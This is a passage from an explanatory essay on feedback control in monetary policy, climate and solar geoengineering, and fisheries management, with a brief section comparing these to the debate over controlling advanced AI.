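In this formula, r is the interest rate in per cent, p is inflation over the past year, and y is the percentage by which the country's output is above its trend. The 2 in brackets is the inflation target, and the 2 at the end is the normal interest rate after subtracting inflation. With inflation at 2 per cent and output on trend, the formula gives 2 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 4 per cent. With inflation at 8 per cent and output still on trend, it gives 8 + 0 + 3 + 2 = 13 per cent.

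In this example inflation has risen by 6 points and the interest rate by 9. The rate has to rise by more than inflation because borrowers repay in money that has lost value. They respond to the real interest rate, roughly the stated rate minus inflation, which here goes up from 2 to 5 per cent. If the bank had added only half a point for each extra point of inflation, it would have set a rate of 7 per cent, and the real rate would have fallen to minus 1. The bank would have believed it was fighting inflation, but it would have created a positive feedback loop in which higher inflation made borrowing cheaper, people spent more, and inflation rose further.

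Hetzel (2000), in *The Taylor Rule*, reports Taylor's view that the Fed made this mistake before 1979 and then stopped. The economist Athanasios Orphanides objected that officials never know y when they need it. In the 1970s they thought output was far below trend, and applying the formula to the figures they had would have produced rates much like the ones they chose.

Taylor did not want officials to apply the formula mechanically, since they also have to judge whether a jump in prices is temporary. The formula's great advantage is that it does not depend on having the right model of the economy. Taylor cites a comparison of nine substantially different models, in which rules that responded to prices and output did better overall than rules that responded to the money supply or the exchange rate. Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland make this a general test, counting a simple rule as good if it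 performs reasonably close to the best policy in each of several rival models.

### How people adapt to being steered

Asso, Kahn and Leeson (2007) count A. W. H. Phillips among the forerunners of the Taylor rule. Phillips, trained as an engineer, showed in 1958 that British wages had risen faster in years of low unemployment. Some economists concluded that a government could buy lower unemployment with slightly higher inflation. In what economists call the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas explained in 1976 that this kind of reasoning is flawed because a pattern in past data depends partly on what people expected at the time, and a new policy changes what they expect.

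Suppose workers expect prices to rise by 2 per cent and settle for 2 per cent more pay. If the government then lets prices rise by 5 per cent, real wages fall and firms hire more people. The next year workers expect 5 per cent inflation and ask for a matching raise. Firms then have no reason to keep the extra workers, so unemployment returns to its earlier level while inflation stays above 2 per cent.

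The economist Arnold Kling recalls in *Essay backup* that graduate students in the late 1970s were still taught that enough mathematics and statistics would eventually let them predict and control the economy. Lucas had undermined that hope, but he had not shown that steering the economy was impossible. Taylor (2013) writes in *Policymaking After Rational Expectations* that the new work on expectations strengthened the case for policy rules. A predictable policy helps if people's behaviour depends on the policy they expect.

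In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, described a related problem, now called Goodhart's law. A statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. Targets for the money supply are the classic example. By definition MV = PY, where M is the amount of money, V is the number of times a year that people spend each unit of it, P is the price level and Y is output. If V is steady, a central bank can slow the rise in prices by slowing the growth of M. In the 1970s V looked steady enough for several central banks to try this.

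In 1980 the British government aimed to limit growth in a broad measure of money, which included most bank deposits, to between 7 and 11 per cent over the following year. It grew by well over 15 per cent, partly because the authorities had just lifted a limit on bank deposits, and business that banks had moved elsewhere to avoid the limit came back. Yet inflation fell from about 22 per cent in May 1980 to under 4 per cent three years later, so anyone who relied on the money supply to guide policy would have badly misread the situation. In the United States, banks began to pay interest on ordinary current accounts, savers moved money into them, and the Fed's main measure of money stopped tracking spending, so the Fed stopped using it to guide policy in 1982.

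### The Volcker disinflation and inflation targets

When Paul Volcker became chairman of the Fed in August 1979, US consumer prices were rising by more than 11 per cent a year, and inflation reached nearly 15 per cent the following spring. The Fed raised its interest rate above 19 per cent in 1981. By mid-1983 inflation was below 3 per cent. Unemployment had risen from 6 per cent when Volcker took office to 10.8 per cent at the end of 1982, and did not return to 6 per cent until 1987.

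The Fed did this without knowing which firms would hold down their prices or which workers would lose their jobs. But it took almost four years and especially hurt builders, farmers and others who depended on loans, however much they had contributed to the inflation. Hayek's 1974 forecast had proved broadly right, but most economists blame the unemployment on high interest rates, whereas Hayek expected it among workers whom inflation had drawn into jobs that could not last.

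In 1990 New Zealand became the first country to adopt a numerical target for inflation itself. Canada and Britain followed within three years, and the Fed announced a goal of 2 per cent in 2012. A public target uses the adaptation Lucas described. If firms and workers expect 2 per cent inflation, they set prices and wages accordingly, which helps bring it about. Because the central bank targets inflation directly, it also no longer depends on a steady link between money and prices.

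### Good policy or good luck

From the mid-1980s until the 2008 financial crisis, inflation in rich countries was low and recessions were mostly mild. Central bankers took some of the credit. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson estimated in 2002 that better policy explained only 20 to 30 per cent of the fall in the volatility of US output, and that smaller shocks explained most of the rest.

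*Historical Performance of Rule-Like Monetary Policy* (2023), a study of nine countries, gives policy more credit for steady inflation. It compares the interest rates that countries set with those that rules would have produced from the data officials had at the time. Inflation was steadier when policy was closer to the rules, and the timing of the changes suggests that policy was the cause. But a severe shock can both unsettle prices and lead officials to depart from a rule that was easier to follow in calm times. Taylor (2011), in *The Rules-Discretion Cycle in Monetary and Fiscal Policy*, addresses this question by examining the swings between rules and discretion since the 1960s, though there were too few to settle much.

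When a control works, its effect is hard to measure. In a house with a good thermostat, the furnace burns more fuel on cold days and the indoor temperature hardly changes. Someone who looked only at fuel use and indoor temperature would conclude that the furnace did nothing. Similarly, if a central bank offset every shock to inflation, its interest rates would change while inflation stayed steady, and the rates would appear to have no effect.

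### The surge after 2021

In 2021 prices began to rise quickly in most rich countries as spending recovered from the pandemic faster than supply. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then drove up energy and food prices. At first the Fed expected inflation to pass, and it kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022, when US inflation was about 8 per cent. With inflation at that level and output on trend, the Taylor rule gives an interest rate of 13 per cent. The Fed raised its rate to a range of 5.25 to 5.5 per cent, where it stopped in July 2023. Inflation peaked at 9.1 per cent in June 2022 and had fallen to about 3 per cent a year later, while unemployment stayed below 4 per cent.

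Supporters of rules thought the Fed had acted much too late. *John Taylor and the Revival of the Rules-versus-Discretion Debate* (Clerc, 2026) reviews three volumes that Taylor co-edited, the first titled *How Monetary Policy Got Behind the Curve*. Yet inflation fell by two thirds without an interest rate near 13 per cent or a recession like Volcker's. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard traced most of the early surge to energy, food and shortages, which interest rates do little to influence. Inflation also rose and fell at about the same time in Britain and the euro area, which suggests shared causes. Central bankers reply that people still expected inflation to return to about 2 per cent, so workers did not demand pay rises to match 9 per cent inflation. If so, policy mattered a good deal, but through a reputation that central banks had earned decades earlier.

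Inflation has not returned to target. According to EconoTimes' *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month* (2026), consumer prices in September 2026 were 3.7 per cent higher than a year before, and the index that the Fed uses for its target was up 3.6 per cent. That month the Federal Reserve (2026) voted 12 to 0 to raise its rate. Xinhua's *U.S. Fed holds interest rate steady ahead of midterm elections* (2026) reports that this was the first increase in three years, and that in October two of the twelve voters wanted another but the majority kept the range at 3.75 to 4 per cent. The Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh (2026), said in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* that inflation had been above the goal for close to six years and that he was "unwilling and unable" to call financial conditions tight.

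With inflation at 3.6 per cent and output on trend, Taylor's formula gives a federal funds rate of 6.4 per cent. Many economists now put the normal real rate below Taylor's 2 per cent, but even 1 per cent would give 5.4. The Fed also lacked an annual inflation rate for October. Cameron (2026), in *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*, reports that prices rose by 0.4 per cent that month, but that the Labor Department could not give an annual rate because a government shutdown had interrupted its data collection a year earlier.

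US consumer prices rose by 22.0 per cent over the five years to October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026* (2026). At the Fed's target of 2 per cent a year, they would have risen by about 10 per cent. The Fed does not try to undo the difference, because forcing prices down could cause another deep recession. Prices will therefore probably stay about a tenth higher than people who trusted the target in 2021 had reason to expect.

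## Weather and climate

Economists still disagree about how much the Fed's interest rate contributed to the fall in inflation after 2022. Climate scientists better understand the effect of carbon dioxide. They can estimate how much each extra tonne warms the planet, although they cannot forecast the weather a month ahead. The Lucas critique does not apply to air and water, because they have no expectations that a new policy could change. The difficulty lies with the people who burn coal and oil and the governments that would have to agree on limits.

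Weather is the state of the atmosphere at a particular place and time. Climate is the average and usual range of a place's weather over about thirty years.

### Why detailed forecasts fail after about two weeks

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple computer simulation of the weather from the middle of an earlier run. He typed in 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while, then diverged until the two no longer resembled each other. Mathematicians call a system chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow like this, even though fixed rules determine every step.

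Forecasters never know the exact state of the atmosphere, so their errors grow too. In 1969 Lorenz argued that each improvement in instruments would extend forecasts by less than the one before. Small features such as gusts change faster than large ones such as storms, and errors in the small features soon spread to the large ones. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half the size changes about 1.6 times as fast. If halving the distance between weather stations adds one day to a useful forecast, the next halving adds about 0.63 of a day and the one after that about 0.4. An endless series of halvings would add less than three days in total.

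The usual two-week limit on forecasts is older than that argument. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) traces it to the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, who in the 1960s measured how fast errors grew in early computer models. The paper also challenges the limit. It used machine learning to adjust the starting conditions of past forecasts, and the adjusted forecasts stayed accurate for at least 33 days. But the adjustments relied on records of the later weather, which forecasters don't have when they make a forecast. AI weather models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is, because Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that a leading model did not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors.

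In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann hoped that computers would let people steer the weather with small, well-timed interventions. Engineers have since steered simple chaotic systems this way in laboratories, but not the weather.

### Cumulative emissions and warming

We can predict that London will be colder in December next year than in June, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on 12 December. The seasons depend on how much sunlight arrives, which doesn't change if today's wind measurements are wrong. The climate as a whole also depends on energy, specifically the balance between what reaches the Earth as sunlight and what leaves as infrared radiation. Storms move heat around without changing this balance much. Carbon dioxide absorbs some of the outgoing radiation, so the surface warms until as much energy leaves as arrives.

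Warming rises almost in a straight line with the total carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, according to the *Summary for Policymakers* (2021) from the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research. Each 1,000 billion tonnes likely adds between 0.27 and 0.63°C, with a best estimate of 0.45°C. This is still the panel's latest range, since its next full assessment is in preparation.

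People emit about 40 billion tonnes a year, so at the best estimate one year's emissions add:

40 × 0.45 / 1,000 = 0.018°C

The low end of the range gives 0.011°C a year and the high end 0.025°C. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) uses a similar figure. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog's copy of UNEP's summary, puts five years of emissions at about 200 billion tonnes and the resulting warming at about 0.1°C, compared with 0.09°C from the formula.

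The planet is warming faster than carbon dioxide alone would explain. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) puts human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025 and its recent rate at 0.27°C a decade. Methane and other gases account for part of the extra warming, as does cleaner air, which has fewer pollution particles to reflect sunlight.

The line is nearly straight because several effects that would each bend it roughly cancel out. Each additional tonne of carbon dioxide in the air traps a little less heat than the one before. But as emissions accumulate, the oceans and forests absorb a smaller share of each tonne, and the deep ocean draws less heat away from the surface. No law of physics requires these effects to cancel so closely, and the relation might not hold at much higher levels of warming.

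Emissions are an awkward way to control the planet's temperature because they determine only how fast it rises. If countries halved their emissions tomorrow, the planet would keep warming at roughly half the rate. Warming from carbon dioxide stops only at net zero, when people remove as much from the air as they put into it. A central bank that has raised its interest rate too far can lower it at the next meeting, but to bring the temperature back down, people would have to take carbon dioxide out of the air. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) estimates that new removal methods, excluding tree planting, currently offset less than thirty minutes' worth of fossil emissions each year.

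### Climate sensitivity and tipping points

Scientists are less sure how strongly the climate responds in the long run. Their usual measure is climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed at that level. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. Clouds cause much of the uncertainty, because they both reflect sunlight and trap heat, and a warmer world may have more or fewer of each kind of cloud. The range has narrowed slowly since 1979, when a committee under Charney estimated 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC still gave that as its likely range in 2013.

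Tipping points are levels of warming beyond which a change sustains itself. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into lower, warmer air and melts faster, in a positive feedback loop. Xinhua's *UNEP urges sustained action to cap global warming, avert climate breakdown* (2026) lists the systems that most concern UNEP: the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica, the Amazon rainforest, and the Atlantic currents that carry heat north. Nobody knows exactly where the thresholds lie, and they can't be inferred from the linear relationship between emissions and temperature. Cooling the planet would not necessarily restore an ice sheet that had collapsed.

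These gaps are serious, but lower emissions mean less warming at every value in the IPCC's range.

### The emissions gap

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each year, UNEP estimates the emissions gap, the difference between what countries have pledged and what those goals require. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the latest edition, from October 2026, describes a breach of 1.5°C as "imminent and unavoidable". In the best scenario still possible, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century and then decline. That would require cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but current pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent if countries kept all of them.

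According to Global Issues' *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (2026), which republishes a UN News report, warming would reach 2.8°C this century under current policies. Fully meeting climate pledges would lower this only to 2.6°C. Both projections are higher than a year earlier, partly because the United States has left the Paris Agreement.

Emissions growth has slowed, from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year since then, and UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have contributed. The Global Carbon Project expects fossil carbon dioxide emissions to fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026. It attributes the fall to solar and wind power and to the conflict in Iran, which made oil scarce and expensive. Emissions from increased fires and forest damage in Southeast Asia will probably outweigh this fall, so total carbon dioxide emissions are likely to rise from 42.8 to 43.3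 billion tonnes. At that rate, in less than four years the world will have emitted enough to cause 1.5°C of warming.

Much of the failure to cut emissions faster comes from the gap between what a country gains from its own cuts and what the world gains. Suppose that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage worldwide, and that one country suffers 2 per cent of all climate damage. That country avoids $4 of damage to itself for each tonne it does not emit. If it considers only itself, it will make only the cuts that cost less than $4 a tonne, although the world would gain from any cut that costs less than $200. Every other country faces a similar choice. All of them could be better off under a treaty that bound everyone, but each would do better still if the others complied and it did not. This failure of coordination can occur even when everyone understands the problem and has an effective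 way to address it.

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger think this explanation is overrated. They argued in 2020 that governments do not usually wait to see what other countries will do, and that the decisive fights are domestic, between industries that would lose from climate policy and those that would gain. The American withdrawal fits their account fairly well, since control of policy passed from one domestic coalition to another. If they are right, a stricter treaty would achieve less than its supporters hope. Under either explanation, the obstacle is getting people to agree, within countries or between them, and not ignorance of what reduces warming.

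### Why the ozone layer was easier

Governments have solved a problem of this kind before. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and countries adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* notes that the protocol is one of the few treaties every country has ratified.

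Countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the substances the Montreal Protocol bans, according to Meteorological Technology International's *ozone layer on course to recover in 40 years*. Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery* (2025) reports that the 2025 ozone hole was the fifth smallest since 1992. Recovery is slow because some CFCs stay in the air for a century. According to the 2022 scientific assessment, as reported in the magazine Geographical, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

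CFCs were a much smaller part of the economy than fossil fuels, which still supply about four fifths of the world's energy. A handful of chemical companies made most CFCs. The largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market and could expect to sell the substitutes. Skin cancer also frightened voters, and American officials calculated that the United States would benefit from cutting CFCs even if few other countries did. The cuts were cheap enough that large countries had reason to make them alone.

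The Montreal Protocol then changed the incentives for other countries. The economist Scott Barrett emphasises its ban on trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, which made staying out costly. From 1990, a fund paid poorer countries' costs of switching away from CFCs. The Paris Agreement has no comparable penalty, and each country chooses its own emissions target.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol had flaws, so negotiators kept amending it. Many of the first substitutes for CFCs were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 countries agreed to phase those down too. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again within about two years.

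The treaty exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use up in making other chemicals, because its drafters assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that emissions from this exempted use are now delaying the ozone layer's recovery.

### Solar geoengineering as a control problem

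Because emissions are falling too slowly, some researchers are also studying solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting more sunlight back into space. In the most studied method, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it would form a haze of tiny reflective droplets. Volcanoes do this naturally. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or two.

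Nobody knows exactly how much cooling a tonne of sulphur dioxide would bring, but a controller can cope with that by measuring the result and adjusting the injections. Suppose planners want 1°C of cooling and believe that each million tonnes a year provides 0.1°C, so they inject 10 million tonnes a year. If the true figure is 0.07°C, they get only 0.7°C. Each year, they then raise the annual injection by 5 million tonnes for each degree of cooling still missing. Ignoring the slow response of the oceans, the shortfall drops from 0.3°C to about 0.2°C in the next year and about 0.05°C by the fourth. The injections settle near 14 million tonnes a year, even though the planners never learn the true figure. The Taylor rule similarly works tolerably under several models of the economy.

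But the correction can be too large. If the planners added 30 million tonnes for each missing degree, they would overshoot, then cut back too far, and miss the target by more each year.

In 2017 Ben Kravitz, Douglas MacMartin and colleagues tested a rule of this kind in a detailed climate model. As *Kicking the Can Down the Road* (2024) describes the method, the model injects sulphur dioxide at four latitudes, 30 and 15 degrees north and south of the equator, at a height of about 21.5 kilometres. At the end of each simulated year the rule compares three temperature measures with their targets and sets new injection rates for the next. If T is the temperature at latitude ψ, and the averages cover the whole surface of the Earth, the measures are:

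- T0 = average of T
- T1 = average of T × sin ψ
- T2 = average of T × (3 sin²ψ − 1) / 2

T0 is the global average temperature. T1 rises when the northern hemisphere warms more than the southern, which matters because tropical rains shift towards the warmer hemisphere. T2 rises when the poles warm more than the tropics. One injection site could hold T0 steady but would leave T1 and T2 uncontrolled. In general, a controller needs at least as many independent inputs as quantities it must hold steady.

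In the simulation, the rule kept all three measures close to their 2020 levels until 2099, despite very high emissions and the model's natural variability. By the last year, the rule required injecting 51 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, roughly three times what Pinatubo released, and injections on that scale would have had to continue every year. But the targets were annual averages, so summers were somewhat too cool and winters too warm. Rainfall also fell below its 2020 level.

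Later work has used more modest goals, such as bringing warming down to 1°C from 2035. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (2026) compares when the effects of the four-latitude rule and simpler schemes, including a single injection point at the equator, would stand out from natural variation. A controller's design has to account for this timing, because a rule that reacts to every warm year will mostly react to noise.

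Rainfall has proved harder to control than temperature. *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (2026) cites earlier simulations that restored rainfall only after researchers added it to the three temperature targets. Its own experiments aimed at the full pattern of land temperatures and came close to restoring rainfall without targeting it. But those experiments applied the cooling directly at the surface, which is much easier than using aircraft to release aerosols that then spread and settle.

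### Objections to solar geoengineering

A feedback rule corrects only the quantities it measures. Carbon dioxide would keep acidifying the oceans whatever the temperature, and a region could lose rain while all three averages stayed on target. Sulphate droplets can also damage the ozone layer, so the 2026 edition of NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* covers the effects of aerosol injection.

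The Kravitz simulations also show that the rule can control a climate model, but not that it can control the real climate. Feedback corrects for a wrong estimate of how strongly the aerosols cool, but not for a side effect missing from the model or for droplets that clump together and fall out sooner than expected. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* proposes to reduce such errors in stages, from laboratory work to small outdoor releases and then larger ones. It estimates that the two outdoor stages would cost between $340 million and $1.3 billion, and that the larger releases would remove about two thirds of the uncertainty over how well the method cools. Gruener (2026) presents the roadmap in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* and concedes that after six decades nobody can say whether the world could use this method responsibly.

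Once started, injections would be hard to stop, because the droplets last only a year or two while much of the carbon dioxide lasts for centuries. If injections were masking 1°C of warming and then stopped for good, most of that warming could return within about a decade, nearly four times as fast as the planet is warming now, which researchers call termination shock. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that the danger is smaller than it looks, because a gap of a few months would do little harm and several countries could keep spare aircraft ready. Their argument depends on the backups surviving any war or collapse severe enough to stop the flights. The safest approach is to use injections only temporarily, while emissions fall to zero, but countries may delay cutting emissions if injections are holding off the warming.

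Injection may be cheap enough for one large country to act alone, so the country that wants the most cooling could impose it on everyone else. The economist Martin Weitzman called this the free-driver problem, the reverse of the usual problem with emissions, where countries do too little because others share the benefit. However, *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, reports research that finds a rogue takeover of the global "thermostat" unlikely. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) is more concerned about states and companies that pursue the technology for strategic advantage while the rules lag behind. Because weather is chaotic, a country that suffered a drought after injections began could never be sure whether they had caused it.

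There is no international agreement on deploying solar geoengineering. The campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement wants governments to rule it out because the campaign believes it cannot be governed fairly. Tennessee and Florida have banned it. Supporters of research continue to organise, sometimes in private. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a private meeting of researchers, advocates and funders that autumn. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) gives European officials four scenarios set in 2036 so that they can practise the decisions before they have to make them.

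### Climate in the debate about AI

A system's averages can be controllable even when its details are unpredictable, as the relation between emissions and warming shows. This weakens an argument sometimes made by people who doubt that AI is controllable, which is that if a difference in the fourth decimal place can change a storm, nobody could foresee what a system as intricate as an advanced AI will do. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of the research group AI Impacts argued in 2023 that chaos would also prevent even a superintelligent AI from forecasting the world in detail, so people should not assume it would foresee every countermeasure. However, controlling an AI system's average conduct might not be enough, because a few rare actions might matter far more.

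Climate policy gives pessimists a better argument. Scientists agreed on the cause of warming decades ago and governments had an effective policy tool, yet emissions are still close to their record. AI companies and the countries that host them face a similar temptation to let others slow down first. Optimists cite the Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs, and note that only a few firms make the most advanced AI chips, much as a few firms made CFCs. The comparison is weaker on substitutes, because DuPont had another product to sell, while no AI company has an equally profitable alternative to more capable models.

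Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told Reuters in 2023 that the remedy for climate change is easy to state, since people only have to stop burning carbon, but that it was not at all clear what anyone should do about AI. Researchers have since proposed several measures, including limits on the computing power that developers may use to train a model. But nobody has an equivalent for AI of the estimate that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted causes 0.45°C of warming, so a government that set such a limit could not calculate how much it had reduced the risk.

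## Fisheries, invasive species and pests

A government can calculate how a catch limit will affect a fish stock if it knows how many fish there are. Nobody can count them, so scientists estimate the number from samples, and they may learn only years later that they were badly wrong. Populations also respond to what people do to them. Rabbits develop resistance to a virus used to control them, and cats that run short of rabbits start eating seabirds.

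### The collapse of the northern cod

Northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. People fished them for centuries with small boats, until large trawlers arrived in the 1950s. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) puts the peak catch at 810,000 tonnes in 1968. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles and restricted foreign fleets. It then adopted the seemingly cautious policy of catching about a fifth of the fishable stock each year.

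The stock did recover somewhat in the 1980s, but far less than scientists believed. They relied partly on a yearly survey, in which a research ship trawled at randomly chosen spots, and partly on commercial trawlers' catch per hour. Cod gather in dense shoals, and commercial crews with good sonar kept finding the shoals that remained, so their catch per hour stayed high while the stock shrank. An unusually high survey result in 1986 added to the optimism. Inshore fishermen, who set their gear near the coast and waited for cod to come, complained throughout the decade that fewer were coming.

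In early 1989 the scientists concluded that they had been overestimating the stock and that the fleet was taking at least twice the intended share. Keeping to the policy would have meant a catch of about 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous year's limit of 266,000. The government feared for jobs in the fishing towns and allowed 235,000. In July 1992 it closed the fishery, which put about 30,000 people out of work. The stock kept shrinking until 1995. In 2003 the committee that advises Canada on endangered wildlife estimated that cod in the region had declined by 97 per cent since the early 1970s and by more than 99 per cent since the early 1960s.

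Overfishing was only one cause of the cod collapse. The water was exceptionally cold, and the stock of capelin, a small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that natural mortality among cod aged five and over peaked around 1992 to 1994, at a rate that would kill about 92 per cent of them within a year even without fishing. Some biologists suspect that many of the deaths counted as natural were unrecorded deaths from fishing, such as those of small cod that crews threw back dead. A quota cannot prevent deaths from cold or hunger, though more cod would have survived if the stock had been larger.

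### Fixed quotas and fixed fractions

A simple model explains why the form of a fishing rule matters as well as its size. Let B be the stock in tonnes, and suppose that without fishing it grows each year by:

0.4 × B × (1 − B / 1,000,000)

A small stock grows by nearly 40 per cent a year. Growth slows as food runs short, and stops at 1,000,000 tonnes, the most the sea can support. The largest sustainable catch equals the yearly increase when the stock is at half that level, which is 0.4 × 500,000 × 0.5 = 100,000 tonnes.

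If the government sets a fixed quota of 110,000 tonnes when the stock is at 500,000, the stock loses only 10,000 tonnes in the first year, too little for any survey to detect. But a smaller stock grows by less, so the losses increase each year. After ten years 387,000 tonnes are left, after twenty years 89,000, and in the twenty-second year there are not enough fish to fill the quota. Even a quota of exactly 100,000 is unsafe, because one bad year pushes the stock below half of capacity and it never recovers.

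If the government instead lets the fleet take 20 per cent of the stock each year, the stock again settles at 500,000 tonnes, where growth is also 20 per cent, and the catch is again 100,000. But this rule corrects mistakes. If scientists believe the stock is 500,000 when it is 300,000, the fleet takes 100,000 in the first year and the stock drops to 284,000. If they then measure it correctly, the next catch is about 57,000, and within ten years the stock is back to about 450,000. The rule creates a negative feedback loop, much as the Taylor rule does for inflation.

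Canada's policy in the 1980s was a rule of this second, safer kind, but it still failed because scientists overestimated the stock every year. In the model, if they always overestimate it by half, the fleet actually takes 30 per cent and the stock settles at 250,000 tonnes. If they always estimate it at twice its true size, the fleet takes 40 per cent, which is more than the stock can ever grow, and the stock dies out.

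### The disputed reopening

The model overestimates how quickly the cod recover. In the model, if fishing stops with 20,000 tonnes left, the stock is back at 500,000 in eleven years. The real cod stayed scarce through the 1990s, increased mainly between 2010 and 2016, and then hardly changed until 2024. Small inshore fisheries continued for most of this time, but since 2004 fishing has killed less than 5 per cent of the older cod each year. A fisheries minister has little influence over the shortage of capelin that, by Fisheries and Oceans Canada's estimate, accounts for most of the natural deaths since 2010.

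The government lifted the closure in 2024, after its scientists revised their model and the limit reference point, the size below which they class a stock as critically depleted. It allowed a total catch of 21,317 tonnes in the first season and 42,867 in the next. The limit reference point is now 40 per cent of the stock size that gives the largest sustainable catch, and a stock counts as healthy above 80 per cent of that size. In the simple model, those thresholds would be 200,000 and 400,000 tonnes.

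The 2026 assessment estimates the spawning stock (fish old enough to breed) at 542,000 tonnes, with a range of 423,000 to 696,000, and gives a 70 per cent probability that the stock is healthy. ECO Magazine's *Northern Cod Enters Healthy Zone for First Time Since 1992 Moratorium* calls it the largest spawning stock of any cod population in the world. FFAW-Unifor, the fishers' union, welcomed the result in *Northern Cod Assessment Shows Stock in Healthy Zone* (2026). But Oceana Canada, a conservation group, objects in *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* that the new label comes largely from lower benchmarks rather than more cod.

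Oceana is partly right. The government's scientists write that the stock's apparent condition has tended to improve "more than is supported by changes in absolute biomass alone". But their estimates do show an increase, from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026. It is harder to say how far to trust those estimates. Scientists check for the kind of error made in the 1980s by adding each new year of data and seeing whether their estimates for earlier years shift. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) found that they did, though this time the model had been underestimating the spawning stock. The 2026 assessment fixed the problem by leaving out all data from tagged fish since 2020. Those data conflicted with the surveys and catches, and nobody has established why.

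An error in the stock estimate would do less harm now than in 1989. The authorised catch of 42,867 tonnes is about 8 per cent of the estimated spawning stock, and would still be 16 per cent if the true stock were half as large. Fishing also affects the stock less than it did. With no fishing, the scientists estimate a 21 per cent chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026. Doubling the authorised catch raises that chance to 53 per cent.

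### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

Macquarie Island lies about halfway between New Zealand and Antarctica. Sealers brought cats there in the early nineteenth century, and rabbits followed in the 1870s. By 1978, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Lessons learned from devastating effects of cat eradication on Macquarie Island*, 130,000 rabbits had stripped much of the vegetation. Rangers released the myxoma virus, which is deadly to rabbits, and numbers eventually fell to about 20,000. The plants grew back, but the cats, with fewer rabbits to eat, turned to seabirds. Rangers began removing the cats in 1985 and killed the last one in 2000.

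Rabbit numbers then rose sharply, and the rabbits stripped the slopes again. Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, attributed this to the loss of the cats and estimated that further conservation work would cost more than A$24 million. The story soon became a standard warning about interfering with ecosystems.

Dowding, Murphy and colleagues disputed the explanation later the same year in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*. The only laboratory that made the virus produced its last batch in October 2000, just as the last cats died. Rangers used up the remaining vials over smaller and smaller areas until 2006. The rabbits also had twenty years of regrown plants to eat, and warm autumns may have helped their young survive. Bergstrom's group had calculated that the cats could eat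 almost every rabbit on the island, but the calculation left out breeding. At the rate measured in the 1970s of about 19 young per breeding female in a season, 2,000 females would produce nearly 40,000 more rabbits. Cats had also failed to stop rabbits from becoming established on the island.

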